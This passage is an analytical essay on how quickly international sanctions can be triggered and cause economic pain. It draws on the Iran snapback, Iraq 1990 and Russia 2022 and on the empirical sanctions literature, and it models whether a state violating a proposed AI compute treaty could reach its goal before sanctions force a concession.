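The two forecasts differ largely because they concern different violations. Sensors at a declared plant can show within hours what happened there, but they can't resolve a dispute over access to a suspect site. Neither side expected sanctions alone to stop a rapid dash for a bomb, so they disagreed less about that case than it appeared.

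Nephew's argument is weaker when a violator commits a long series of small breaches, none urgent enough to force a decision. Hayden and colleagues expected this pattern from Iran, and wrote that its cheating would be "always incremental and never egregious".

### How snapback worked

The deal's designers tried to remove the delay at the Security Council with a snapback. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, which started a 30-day period. If no member proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions returned.

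Snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally block new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the Security Council had to pass a resolution to keep sanctions relief in place, so the United States, Britain or France could veto it and bring the sanctions back. The penalties were already written in resolutions from 2006 to 2010, so nobody had to negotiate a new text.

FDD's *FAQ* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favored using the mechanism, describes an optional dispute process of up to 35 days before the 30-day clock, for a total of up to 65 days. Even if all of Nephew's 80 days came before the clock started, the sanctions would return within 110 days of a complaint, leaving more than eight months of a one-year breakout time. But Nephew expected the breakout time to fall to between 6 and 12 months after the first ten years. If it fell to six months, 110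 days would be about 60 percent of it.

### Six years to start a 30-day clock

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In July 2019, Iran began to exceed the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It did so openly, and in 2020 it stated that it would no longer observe the deal's terms, so other governments had little to detect or confirm.

They disagreed about what should follow. Iran argued that the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits after the American withdrawal. The Europeans wanted to save the deal, and when the first Trump administration tried to start a snapback, they blocked it, arguing that the United States was no longer a party.

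Britain, France and Germany finally triggered snapback on August 28, 2025. Grajewski (2025), in *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began*, attributes the timing to two deadlines. The power to use snapback would expire on October 18, and Russia, which might obstruct the procedure, would take over the Council's presidency at the start of that month. The Europeans had first offered to extend the October 18 deadline by six months if Iran resumed talks, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium, but Iran refused.

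The sanctions returned on the night of September 27, 30 days after the notice but more than six years after the first breaches. The new procedure worked as designed, but it shortened only the last stage. Someone still had to decide to give notice, and the Europeans did so only when their power to do it was about to expire.

Six years is too long for a general estimate. The Europeans were partly holding the threat in reserve, and US sanctions already blocked most of Iran's trade while they waited. Still, Hayden and colleagues had expected much of the delay to come from checking evidence and gaining access, but Iran's conduct was public and the delay was almost entirely political.

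Military force also came before the UN sanctions. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection obligations on June 12, 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Murphy 2026). The United States soon joined in.

That finding concerned a different violation, much closer to the slow case that Hayden and colleagues described. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared, and Iran had failed to explain them for more than six years. The IAEA's rules required the board to report its finding to the Security Council, but the board delayed the report at meeting after meeting to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The board made the report on September 9, 2026, 15 months after the finding. Even then, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged new UN penalties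 unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

### Sanctions in force but in dispute

Russia and China reject the restored sanctions, saying that the Europeans had no standing to use snapback and that the UN measures expired in October 2025. Most Council members consider the sanctions binding. Nearly six months after snapback, the UN committee that oversees them had not met, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). In July 2026 it still had no chair.

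The committee was also supposed to have a panel of independent experts to report on sanctions violations, but the Council never reached the consensus needed to appoint its members. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Two weeks later, the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

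The legal date is therefore only the earliest that sanctions could start to put pressure on the violator. The date when the violator's main trading partners start to apply them matters more, and some partners may never do so.

### Sanctions within days

Governments can move much faster. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw the same day and imposed a near-total trade embargo on August 6, with thirteen votes in favor and two abstentions.

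Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Two days later, the United States, the European Commission and several allies announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves, and the main measures were in force by February 28. Russia could veto any Security Council action, so these governments acted under their own laws. They had also had months to prepare, because US intelligence had been warning of an invasion since the previous autumn.

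| Violation | Start | Collective response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait | August 2, 1990 | UN embargo, August 6, 1990 | 4 days |
| Russia invades Ukraine | February 24, 2022 | Freeze on central bank reserves, February 26 to 28, 2022 | 2 to 4 days |
| Iran exceeds the deal's uranium limits | July 2019 | Return of UN sanctions, September 2025 | More than 6 years |
| Iran fails to explain uranium traces | Before June 2019 | Report to the Security Council, September 2026, with no new UN sanctions | More than 7 years |

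After an invasion, governments can skip most of the work in the early stages. Everyone can see the troops, and a border is a much clearer line than a limit on enrichment. The victim is also asking for help, and each day of waiting means more visible loss of lives and territory. When a state exceeds a technical limit, the harm lies in the future, and another month of talks seems to risk little. A penalty may even make matters worse if the violator responds by ending inspections. The National Interest's essay adds that Iran deliberately avoided blatant violations because they were more likely to draw a harsh response. Iran went from several hundred centrifuges to 19,000 in small steps.

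Even fast sanctions can come too late for a sender that needs to act before the violator succeeds. Iraq, for example, had already overrun Kuwait when the embargo began.

### Which kind of case an AI violation would be

Most AI violations would look more like Iran's than like an invasion. The main limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a number of arithmetic operations, and a training run that exceeds it takes no territory and injures nobody. Judging the danger requires a forecast of what the resulting system could do, and governments disagree about such forecasts. A government that doubts superintelligence is near has little reason to give up trade to punish a violation. Bans on research leave even more room for argument, because a violator can claim that a project serves a permitted purpose.

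Some violations would be easier to establish. If a state exceeded the limit at a declared data center with working monitors, evidence could arrive as quickly as Nephew expected it to for Iran's centrifuges. If the state renounced the agreement and resumed training in public, no further proof would be needed. But Iran also renounced its limits in public, and the Europeans waited another five years. An open violation leads to faster sanctions only if other governments have already decided how to respond, as the allies largely had before February 2022.

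Fear might also speed up the response. Governments convinced that a rival was months from a decisive strategic advantage could treat a forbidden training run as an attack. But the events of June 2025 suggest that such alarm may lead to force sooner than to sanctions.

Snapback would be harder to arrange for AI. With Iran, it restored penalties that the Council had already imposed, but there are no UN sanctions over AI to restore against the United States or China. The parties would have to write the penalties into the agreement and suspend them from the start. Otherwise, either country could veto UN action against itself, and a coalition would have to act outside the UN, as it did against Russia. Some AI proposals go further and make the penalties automatic.

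These cases suggest rough starting figures for the time from clear evidence to a first sanction. A coalition with penalties ready might sanction an open violation within days or weeks. With a procedure like the one for Iran and a member willing to start it promptly, one to four months is plausible. For a disputed violation with no such procedure, a year or more is a safer assumption, since the IAEA's board took 15 months just to pass on a finding it had already made. Each figure excludes the time needed to notice and confirm the violation.

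## Measuring how long sanctions take to hurt and to change policy

The claim that sanctions take years to work can mean that the target's economy takes years to suffer or that its government takes years to give in. The evidence supports the second meaning much better than the first. Heavy sanctions can set off a financial crisis within days, and most of the measurable damage to growth comes in the first few years. Governments usually hold out for longer, and most never make the concession the sender wanted.

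How long sanctions take to cause serious pain depends on what counts as serious. A reasonable working threshold is a loss of 5 percent of national output, compared with what the country would have produced without sanctions. *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) estimates that a major armed conflict lowers annual growth by a little over 2 percentage points, so a country at war would take more than two years to lose 5 percent.

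### How quickly economies lose output

The largest estimates concern sanctions by the United Nations, which all member states must apply. Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2014), in *The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth*, studied 68 countries that faced UN or US sanctions between 1976 and 2012. They compared growth in years with and without sanctions, and controlled for wars, political repression and changes in democracy, because these often provoke sanctions and can also harm an economy directly.

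UN sanctions lowered annual growth in income per head by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Embargoes on nearly all economic activity lowered it by more than 5 points. The effect weakened over time and was no longer statistically detectable after ten years. US sanctions lowered annual growth by only 0.5 to 0.9 points, for about seven years.

The published version, *The impact of UN and US economic sanctions on GDP growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2015), widened the sample to 160 countries, 67 of which had faced sanctions. UN sanctions still reduced growth by more than 2 percentage points a year. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) reports that this adds up to a loss of 25.5 percent of output over ten years.

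Gutmann and colleagues later found a smaller and shorter effect. They used an event study, which lines up sanctions episodes by their starting year and measures what happened in each year before and after. Their data cover 158 countries from 1960 to 2016 and sanctions by the UN, the United States and the European Union. They compared sanctioned countries with countries that had been threatened with sanctions but not yet sanctioned.

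Growth fell by 1.32 percentage points in the first year and 1.50 in the second, which left income per head about 2.8 percent lower. There was no clear further damage after that, but the countries didn't regain the lost income, even in the three years after the sanctions ended. Foreign direct investment reacted more strongly and was 37 percent lower in the first year and 47 percent lower in the second.

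The smallest estimate comes from *Do Sanctions Affect Growth?* (Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2022), which tried to separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of the crises that provoke them. It used each sender's general readiness to impose sanctions, which can change for reasons unrelated to the target, to predict how many a given country would face. The United States, for example, began to impose many more sanctions after a 1977 law gave presidents broad power to do so. Each additional sanction reduced income per head by 0.39 percent in the same year but had no statistically significant effect over periods of eight years or more.

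Simple division turns these estimates into times to serious pain.

| Estimate | Size of the effect | Time to a 5 percent loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neuenkirch and Neumeier, near-total UN embargo | More than 5 points of growth a year | Under 1 year |
| Neuenkirch and Neumeier, average UN sanctions | 2.3 to 3.5 points a year | 17 to 26 months |
| Neuenkirch and Neumeier, US sanctions | 0.5 to 0.9 points a year for 7 years | More than 5 years, or never |
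| Gutmann and colleagues, all three senders | 2.8 percent in total over 2 years | Never, on average |
| Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov | 0.39 percent of income per sanction | Never, unless about 13 sanctions are in force |

A near-total embargo by most of the world does not need years to hurt, but sanctions by the United States alone generally do, and in many of those cases the loss never becomes serious.

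### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Neuenkirch and Neumeier measure how being under any UN sanctions affects growth, and lower growth adds to the loss every year. Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov measure how one more sanction affects the level of income. They use the Global Sanctions Database, which covers sanctions since 1950 and counts a travel ban on officials as one case, the same as an oil embargo. They find that trade sanctions did some of the greatest damage, while travel bans had little effect. If the effects simply add up, a country facing ten average sanctions would lose 3.9 percent of its income.

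Gutmann and colleagues also found that sanctions lowered growth by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year during the Cold War and by much less afterward, when governments began to aim sanctions at particular people and companies. They give this as one reason they found a smaller effect than the earlier study.

A harder problem is working out how the target would have fared without sanctions. Libya's output fell by more than half in 2011, when the UN and others imposed sanctions, but Libya was also fighting a civil war, so a simple comparison would include the war's damage in the estimated effect of the sanctions. A simple comparison can also make sanctions look beneficial, as with Singapore, which was under Indonesian sanctions when it became independent in 1965 and began to grow quickly.

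Researchers have tried several remedies, none fully convincing. Neuenkirch and Neumeier checked their result against sanctions that were vetoed in the Security Council, and found no fall in growth in the countries that were spared. But FREE Policy Briefs (2022), a series from a network of economics institutes, objects that a country with a protector on the Council may be larger or better connected, and may prosper for that reason. Gutmann and colleagues probably understate the damage, because the threat of sanctions can itself harm the countries in their comparison group. FREE Policy Briefs describes a 2020 draft by Kwon and his co-authors in which simple comparisons exaggerated the harm from sanctions. In the 2022 version, simple comparisons understate the harm by more than half, and this reversal is a reason to place only moderate confidence in the result.

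Their finding of no long-run effect also does not rule out long-run harm. The calculation holds each country's physical capital constant, so it leaves out any loss from building fewer factories and power stations. That loss could be large, because Gutmann and colleagues find that investment growth falls by about 5 points in the second year of sanctions. Kwon, Syropoulos and Yotov advise caution on this point.

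The best estimate for a particular threat is the one for the most similar sanctions. Someone who assumes that a narrow American sanction will cause losses as large as those from UN sanctions will expect serious economic harm far too soon.

### Lost trade and new customers

A target can lose most of its trade with the sender and still find other customers. *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) estimates that complete trade sanctions eliminate about 58 percent of trade between sender and target, and that the effect seems stronger after five years than at the start. Older statistical methods gave 38 to 45 percent on the same data. But Gutmann and colleagues find a clear effect on the target's total trade only in the second year, when its growth drops by 3.8 points. The sender's trade figures can therefore show the effect of sanctions growing each year while the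 target's economy is no longer getting worse.

After an earlier round of sanctions in 2008, two thirds of Iran's non-oil exports moved to countries that had not imposed sanctions, and its total exports increased, according to a study of Iranian exporters that Djankov and Su describe.

### Iran after 2012 and Russia after 2022

Averages across dozens of countries don't show how a single case unfolds. The sanctions on Iran in 2012 and on Russia in 2022 are the most useful recent examples for judging AI sanctions, because in both cases a large coalition imposed financial and energy sanctions on a sizable economy.

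In January 2012 the European Union agreed to ban imports of Iranian oil starting in July. In March many Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and US law penalized foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. Its currency lost more than half its market value during 2012, much of it within a few days around the start of October. Inflation passed 40 percent in 2013, though subsidy cuts and poor economic management also contributed.

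Russia suffered a faster shock but a milder recession. Within two weeks of the invasion in February 2022, the ruble fell from about 80 per dollar to about 120. The central bank more than doubled its interest rate, to 20 percent, and limited how much money people could move out of the country. By April the ruble was back at its prewar level.

| Year of heavier sanctions | Change in Iran's output | Change in Russia's output |
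|---|---|---|
| First | 2012: −4 to −7 percent | 2022: −1 to −2 percent |
| Second | 2013: 0 to −2 percent | 2023: about +4 percent |
| Third | 2014: +3 to +5 percent | 2024: more than +4 percent |
| Fourth | 2015: about −1 percent | 2025: about +1 percent |

(The ranges reflect later revisions of the official figures.)

Before the invasion, forecasters expected the Russian economy to grow by nearly 3 percent in 2022, so the shortfall that year was about 4 to 5 percent. By the working definition, then, Iran and Russia both reached serious pain, or came close to it, in about a year. Iran's economy recovered in 2014 after an interim nuclear deal lifted some of the sanctions, while Russia's recovered without any sanctions relief.

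Oil explains much of the difference. Iran lost its export income in the first year, but the European embargo on Russian oil shipped by sea began only in December 2022, and until then high prices gave Russia record export earnings. By then Russia had also found new buyers. China and India took close to 75 percent of its crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26 percent in 2021, according to figures in *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). Something similar happened after the weaker sanctions of 2014. Djankov and Su cite an estimate that those sanctions cost Russia $53 billion in exports by the end of 2015, or 7.4 percent of the expected total, before exports to Asia grew strongly.

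Russia's economy later came under strain again. The central bank raised its interest rate to 21 percent in October 2024 to fight inflation, and growth nearly stopped in 2025. War spending and a shortage of workers contributed at least as much as sanctions did, so the slowdown is weak evidence that sanctions do their worst damage late.

The political results also differed. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in November 2013, 22 months after the EU's decision, and signed the full agreement in July 2015. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine at the end of 2025.

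### How often and how soon governments give in

The best-known figures on concessions come from a collection of cases that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott began publishing in the 1980s and later extended. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* summarizes 224 episodes from 1914 to 2014, about a third of which succeeded. In the 204 episodes for which he gives durations, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5 years.

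The researchers define success generously. They grade both the policy outcome and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4, multiply the two grades, and count a score of 9 or more out of 16 as a success. An episode can therefore qualify with two grades of 3, meaning that the sender got part of what it wanted and sanctions helped.

| Type of case | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target is a democracy | 47 percent |
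| Target is partly democratic | 34 percent |
| Target is an autocracy | 27 percent |
| Sender and target were friendly beforehand | 46 percent |
| Relations were neutral | 33 percent |
| Relations were hostile | 18 percent |
| Modest policy change, since 1970 | 16 of 35 |
| Weakening the target's military power, since 1970 | 7 of 23 |
| Stopping a military adventure, since 1970 | 0 of 10 |
| Other major policy change, since 1970 | 8 of 20 |

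A demand that a government give up a project to build superintelligence would belong in one of the last three rows, which together contain 15 successes in 53 attempts, or 28 percent. The odds would probably be worse if the target were also an autocracy on bad terms with the sender. But many hostile targets are autocracies, so multiplying the rates for autocracies and hostile targets would count the same disadvantage twice.

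Other sources give different rates because they define success differently. Dursun Peksen's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), written for the think tank CNAS, puts the chance of some meaningful change in behavior at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most targeted ones. Neuenkirch and Neumeier cite studies in which sanctions fail 65 to 95 percent of the time. The Global Sanctions Database relies on public documents and officials' announcements, and officials who lift sanctions after many years have a reason to say they worked.

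A case's grade also depends on when it is graded. In 2014 Hufbauer provisionally called the Iran sanctions a "marginal failure" because they had brought Iran to negotiate but had not ended its nuclear ambitions. A year later Iran signed the full deal, and the case looked much more like a success, but the United States left the deal three years after that.

### Why the averages mislead

For several reasons, Hufbauer's averages don't show that a sender with less than 4.4 years would be too late, or that one with more would have a good chance.

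The data leave out threats that worked. Hufbauer says, for example, that threats persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The remaining cases therefore include too many stubborn governments and probably overstate how long pressure takes to work. Felbermayr and colleagues see signs of the same bias in the Global Sanctions Database. Before the 1970s, large countries were no more likely to impose sanctions on much smaller ones than on countries nearer their own size, perhaps because the small ones gave in when threatened.

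Among the sanctions that senders impose, those on easy targets end first. Suppose that, of 100 targets, 40 each have a 50 percent chance of giving in every year, while the other 60 never give in and senders abandon those sanctions after eight years. The successful sanctions would last about two years on average and the failed ones eight. A researcher could conclude that short sanctions work better than long ones, but shortening the sanctions on the 60 stubborn targets would not have produced any more successes.

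The length of a failed episode also depends more on the sender than on the target. An episode counts as a failure only when the sender gives up or the researchers stop waiting for a result, and a sender that loses little from its sanctions may leave them in place for decades. Cuba and North Korea have been under sanctions since the mid-twentieth century. Hufbauer's collection divides such long cases into shorter episodes when the sender's goals change, which again lowers the average length.

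Unfinished cases bias the averages in the other direction. Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions from the 1950s that have since ended lasted more than 13 years on average, while those from the 2010s lasted only 2.7 years. Sanctions may have become shorter, but much of the difference arises because the 2010s average leaves out long-lived sanctions that are still in force. A sanction that began in 2015 and had ended by 2023 cannot have lasted more than eight years. The trade study by Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues has a similar limit, since its main sample includes only sanctions that ended before 2019 and lasted 14 years or less.

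Even if the 4.4-year average were free of these problems, it would apply only to targets that eventually gave in. If a third of targets concede, and half of those do so within four years, the chance of a concession within four years is about one in six.

### Whether time favors the sender or the target

In a 1995 article, the economists Peter van Bergeijk and Charles van Marrewijk explained that learning can make sanctions more effective as they continue, while adjustment makes them less so.

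A target often doesn't know at first whether the sender will persist. Suppose it thinks the sender is equally likely to be determined, and never lift the sanctions, or half-hearted, with a 50 percent chance of lifting them each year. Each year the sanctions stay in place, the target should become more confident that the sender is determined, reaching 89 percent after three years. A government that had planned to wait for the sender to lose interest then has a reason to reconsider.

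While sanctions are in force, the target finds new suppliers and moves workers and capital into other industries. Van Bergeijk (2019) stresses in *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?* that these changes take time, so a longer episode gives the target more opportunity to adjust. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions raised Iran's output in some branches of farming by up to 30 percent, as local producers replaced imports.

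The next table combines the two processes. The sanctions cost the target 10 units in the first year, and that cost falls every year as the target adjusts, either slowly or quickly. The expected loss is the cost in the coming year multiplied by the chance that the sanctions will still be in place.

| Years so far | Chance that sanctions continue | Expected loss if costs fall 5 percent a year | Expected loss if costs fall 20 percent a year |
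|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 percent | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 83 percent | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 90 percent | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 94 percent | 8.1 | 4.8 |

If the target adjusts slowly, the pressure to concede grows for two years and then levels off, but if it adjusts quickly, the pressure is greatest on the first day. The numbers are invented, but they show why a sender should find out how easily the target can replace what it loses before expecting the pressure to grow with time.

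Evidence from Iran supports the view that targets adjust to sanctions over time. Van Bergeijk describes a statistical model, built with Sajjad Dizaji, of how the loss of oil and gas income affected Iran's economy and politics. The loss pushed the country toward a more democratic system, but the effect was significant only in the first two years and reversed after six or seven years. Gutmann and colleagues suspect that long sanctions add little pressure for further concessions because the damage to growth comes early.

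For this reason, Peksen and Hufbauer advise senders to impose the harshest measures at the start. Hufbauer reports that, among episodes with ambitious goals, successful sanctions cost the target nearly ten times as much as failed ones. Gradual escalation and long public threats give the target time to prepare. Djankov and Su cite a study in which trade with the sender rose while a threat was pending, because companies were stockpiling. A state planning a forbidden AI project could likewise stockpile chips.

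### What 37 studies say about duration

Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, combined 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. They asked whether success depends on how long the sanctions last and on how much the sender and target traded and how good their relations were beforehand. The original studies often contradict each other, even those in leading journals.

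After correcting for the tendency of journals to publish striking results, Demena and van Bergeijk concluded that sanctions succeed more often when they are short, when the two sides traded a lot, and when they had been on good terms. They also found that the published studies overstate all three effects. In a 2019 article, van Bergeijk had reported from earlier versions of this work that the genuine effects were "always very small". Both conclusions can be true because a small effect can still be statistically significant.

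The finding on duration is the most relevant to a sender that needs quick results, but it is also the least secure. It rests on only 15 of the studies, and 84 percent of the duration data come from versions of the Hufbauer collection, so it is largely a refined version of the 4.4-year and 8.5-year averages. The paper concludes from it that sanctions should be quick and unexpected. But the studies measure how long sanctions stayed in force, not how fast the sender imposed them, and the example of the 100 targets shows how easy cases alone could produce the same pattern. The growth studies give better support for acting quickly, since they find the worst damage in the early years.

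### Estimating both times for a new threat

A judge can still learn from past cases by asking narrower questions of them.

1. Choose cases that resemble the threat in the breadth of the coalition, the kind of sanctions, the target's dependence on the senders and the importance of what they want it to give up. Five close matches are worth more than an average of 200 episodes, most of which concern other kinds of dispute. Include threats that worked without sanctions, and cases that are still going on.
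2. For each case, record the time to serious pain and the time to concession separately, and give each as a range. The starting date alone can change the answer by years, as the table below shows.
3. Estimate separately the chance that no concession ever comes. A failure has no time to concession, and entering it as "8.5 years" would imply that the target gave in at that point.
4. Multiply the chance that a concession comes at all by the share of concessions that arrive before the deadline.

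| Case and starting date | Time to serious pain | Time to concession |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, from the first UN sanctions in December 2006 | About 6 years | 7 years to the interim deal, 8.5 to the full one |
| Iran, from the EU's decision in January 2012 | About 1 year | 22 months to the interim deal, 3.5 years to the full one |
| Russia, from February 2022 | About 1 year, followed by recovery | None by the end of 2025 |

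The earlier starting date for Iran is the better guide for a coalition that plans to escalate gradually, and the later one for a coalition that would begin with its harshest measures. Even the later date makes the sanctions look somewhat more effective than they were, because by then years of diplomacy supported them. The deal also gave Iran something in return by letting it continue to enrich uranium.

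A broad coalition might, for example, demand that a hostile autocracy end a major strategic program. The cases and estimates above suggest that sanctions would take about one to two years to cause serious pain, and from two years to seven or more to win a concession, if they win one at all. Based on Hufbauer's rates for ambitious goals and hostile targets, the chance that the target never concedes is roughly 70 to 80 percent. If that chance is 75 percent and a third of concessions come within three years, the sanctions have about an 8 percent chance of changing the target's policy in that time.

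### When the target is a great power

Most of this evidence comes from cases in which a large economy sanctioned a much smaller one. Hufbauer finds that it makes little difference whether the sender's economy is ten times or two hundred times the size of the target's. We can't infer from this how sanctions would work between economies of nearly equal size. Russia, the largest economy to face sanctions on this scale in recent decades, produced about 2 percent of world output in 2021. China produced about 18 percent and the United States about a quarter.

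The UN estimates apply least well, because China and the United States can veto UN sanctions against themselves. Complete trade sanctions by any sender have also become rare, affecting fewer than one in a thousand pairs of countries since 2003, according to Felbermayr and colleagues.

A great power would be harder to hurt in some ways, because it has a large domestic market and can retaliate. Sanctions usually do little damage to the senders, partly because the senders are much larger than the target. But a coalition that cut off China or the United States would suffer heavy losses from the first month, and some members would probably leave before the target gave in.

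A target's size can also work against it. Russia recovered partly by selling its oil to China and India, but if China were the target, no other country could replace its lost customers on the same scale. China's extensive trade with the countries imposing sanctions would add to the pressure, and such trade is associated with success in the meta-analysis. Sanctions could therefore seriously hurt China sooner than they hurt Russia if the coalition held, but they might never do so if it did not.

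The record on concessions is less encouraging. Hufbauer notes that the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia all resisted Western sanctions, as Japan did before the Second World War. If middle powers imposed sanctions on the United States, they would be targeting a democracy and, for many of them, an old friend, two groups against which sanctions have succeeded 46 and 47 percent of the time. But those rates come mostly from large countries putting pressure on smaller ones, so they are weak evidence of how well smaller countries can pressure a larger one. For a great power that regards AI as vital to its security, a cautious starting estimate is an 80 percent chance that economic pain alone never produces a concession. That estimate should come down only if the government has shown that it would trade the project for something else it wants.

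## Comparing the two timetables with numbers

An analyst who has estimated the breakout time, the time to first sanction and the time to serious pain still has to work out whether the violator would gain more than it loses. The inputs to the calculation below are all illustrative round numbers. Anyone judging a real threat should replace them with estimates made using the methods in the last three sections.

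### What the violator loses before it succeeds

Suppose sanctions begin on the first day of the violation, and the annual loss they cause rises evenly from zero to 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) over three years, then stays there.

After *t* years (for *t* up to 3), the violator is losing 5*t*/3 percent of GDP a year. Its total loss so far is the area of a triangle with base *t* and height 5*t*/3, which is 5*t*²/6 percent of a year's GDP. Each year after the third adds another 5 percent.

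| Threshold comes after | Total losses by then, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 percent |
| 2 years | 3.3 percent |
| 3 years | 7.5 percent |
| 5 years | 17.5 percent |
| 10 years | 42.5 percent |

For short breakout times, the total cost grows with the square of the time, so halving the time cuts the cost to a quarter. A violator that finishes in one year instead of two bears the losses for half as long and at half the average rate. The effect is weaker for long projects, which spend most of their time at the full 5 percent. Going from ten years to five cuts the cost only to about two fifths.

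A late start weakens sanctions for the same reason. If they begin six months into a two-year project, they have only 18 months to run, and the violator loses 1.9 percent of GDP instead of 3.3. Missing the first quarter of the project therefore reduces the penalty by almost half.

If the sanctions continue for ten years after a two-year breakout, their total cost rises from 3.3 percent of GDP to 52.5 percent. The slow start then hardly matters, because sanctions that cost the full 5 percent a year from the first day would total 60 percent over the same twelve years, only a seventh more. The slow start is a serious defect only if the sanctions end when the violator reaches the threshold.

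### The odds that the threshold comes first

So far we have assumed fixed dates, but neither side knows them in advance. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a weapons program in which chance determines when the program advances and when a rival finds out. A simpler version of this idea gives the probability that a violator reaches the threshold before sanctions make it concede.

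In this model, the project has a constant chance of succeeding each month and takes *A* years on average. (*A* is a time here, not an amount of loss as in the first section's inequality.) Sanctions begin after *d* years. From then on, the government has a constant chance of conceding each month and takes *S* more years on average to concede.

The project may succeed during the delay, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−*d*/*A*). If it does not, success and concession are both possible from then on. Success arrives at a rate of 1/*A* a year and concession at a rate of 1/*S*, so the chance that success comes first is its share of the combined rate:

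(1/*A*) / (1/*A* + 1/*S*) = *S*/(*A* + *S*).

The chance that concession comes first is then *A*/(*A* + *S*), but only if the project has not already succeeded during the delay. The threshold therefore comes first with probability

*P* = 1 − e^(−*d*/*A*) × *A*/(*A* + *S*).

The table compares slow sanctions, which start after six months and take five more years on average to win a concession, with very fast ones, which start after about five weeks and take six months.

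| Average time to the threshold (*A*) | Threshold first, slow sanctions (*S* = 5, *d* = 0.5) | Threshold first, fast sanctions (*S* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90 percent | 40 percent |
| 2 years | 78 percent | 24 percent |
| 5 years | 55 percent | 11 percent |
| 10 years | 37 percent | 6 percent |

These figures appear to support the timing objection when sanctions are slow and the project is short, but they overstate how much faster sanctions would help. The formula assumes that every target eventually concedes, and most targets of ambitious sanctions never do. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the government will never concede, in line with the record in the previous section, and that its project will eventually succeed. For a two-year project, the chance that the project reaches the threshold before the government concedes is then 94 percent with slow sanctions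 (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.78) and 81 percent with fast ones. Speed now improves the sender's odds by 13 percentage points instead of 54, because it makes no difference against a government that will never concede.

The constant monthly chance of success is also unrealistic. It gives a project that takes two years on average a 22 percent chance of finishing in its first six months, which is hard to believe if the violator has to build data centers first. If the same project took exactly two years, fast sanctions would come too late 2 percent of the time instead of 24. If a ten-year project took exactly ten years, slow sanctions would come too late 15 percent of the time instead of 37. The formula therefore overstates the chance that sanctions come too late for long projects with a predictable schedule.

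Other errors overstate the sender's chances. The formula gives a government the same chance of conceding in the first months as later, although it is unlikely to concede before the losses have built up. The formula also treats the two processes as independent, but leaders who hear that their project is going well will probably hold out longer, so concessions should become rarer as the threshold gets close.

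### When the gamble pays

The odds above bear on whether sanctions can reverse a violation. Deterrence depends on a calculation that the government makes before it starts. The first section gave the condition for going ahead, which reads as follows if *L* now stands for the losses after the threshold date:

*pV* > *B* + (1 − *p*)*L* + *psL*.

As before, *p* is the violator's estimate of its chance of success, *V* the prize, *B* the losses before the threshold date and *s* the share of *L* that survives success, with all amounts in present value. Dividing by *p* gives the break-even prize, the smallest one that would justify the attempt:

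*V*\* = [*B* + (1 − *p* + *ps*)*L*] / *p*.

With the sanctions described above, a two-year breakout, ten more years of sanctions and a discount rate of 5 percent, *B* is 3.1 percent of a year's GDP and *L* is 35.1 percent. If the violator thinks it has an even chance of success, and success would cancel half of the later losses, the break-even prize is 59 percent of a year's GDP. The next table changes one input at a time.

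| Input | Weaker threat | Stronger threat | Break-even prize, percent of a year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator's chance of success | 90 percent | 20 percent | 25 to 174 |
| Years of sanctions after the threshold date | 2 | 20 | 18 to 92 |
| Annual loss at its peak | 2.5 percent | 10 percent | 29 to 118 |
| Share of later losses that survives success | None | All | 41 to 77 |
| Time for losses to reach their peak | 6 years | None | 48 to 73 |
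| Breakout time | 1 year | 5 years | 54 to 77 |

The violator's confidence has the largest effect. A government that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of success needs a prize seven times as large as a government that is 90 percent sure. Breakout time and the speed of the sanctions, the two inputs central to the timing objection, have the smallest effects.

Timing matters most only if the other premises of the four-premise argument hold. If success is certain and ends all punishment, the break-even prize is *B*, or 3.1 percent of GDP. Sanctions that hurt fully from the first day would raise it to 9.5 percent, and a five-year breakout would raise it to 15 percent. People who find the objection persuasive have usually assumed that success is certain and ends all punishment, whether or not they say so.

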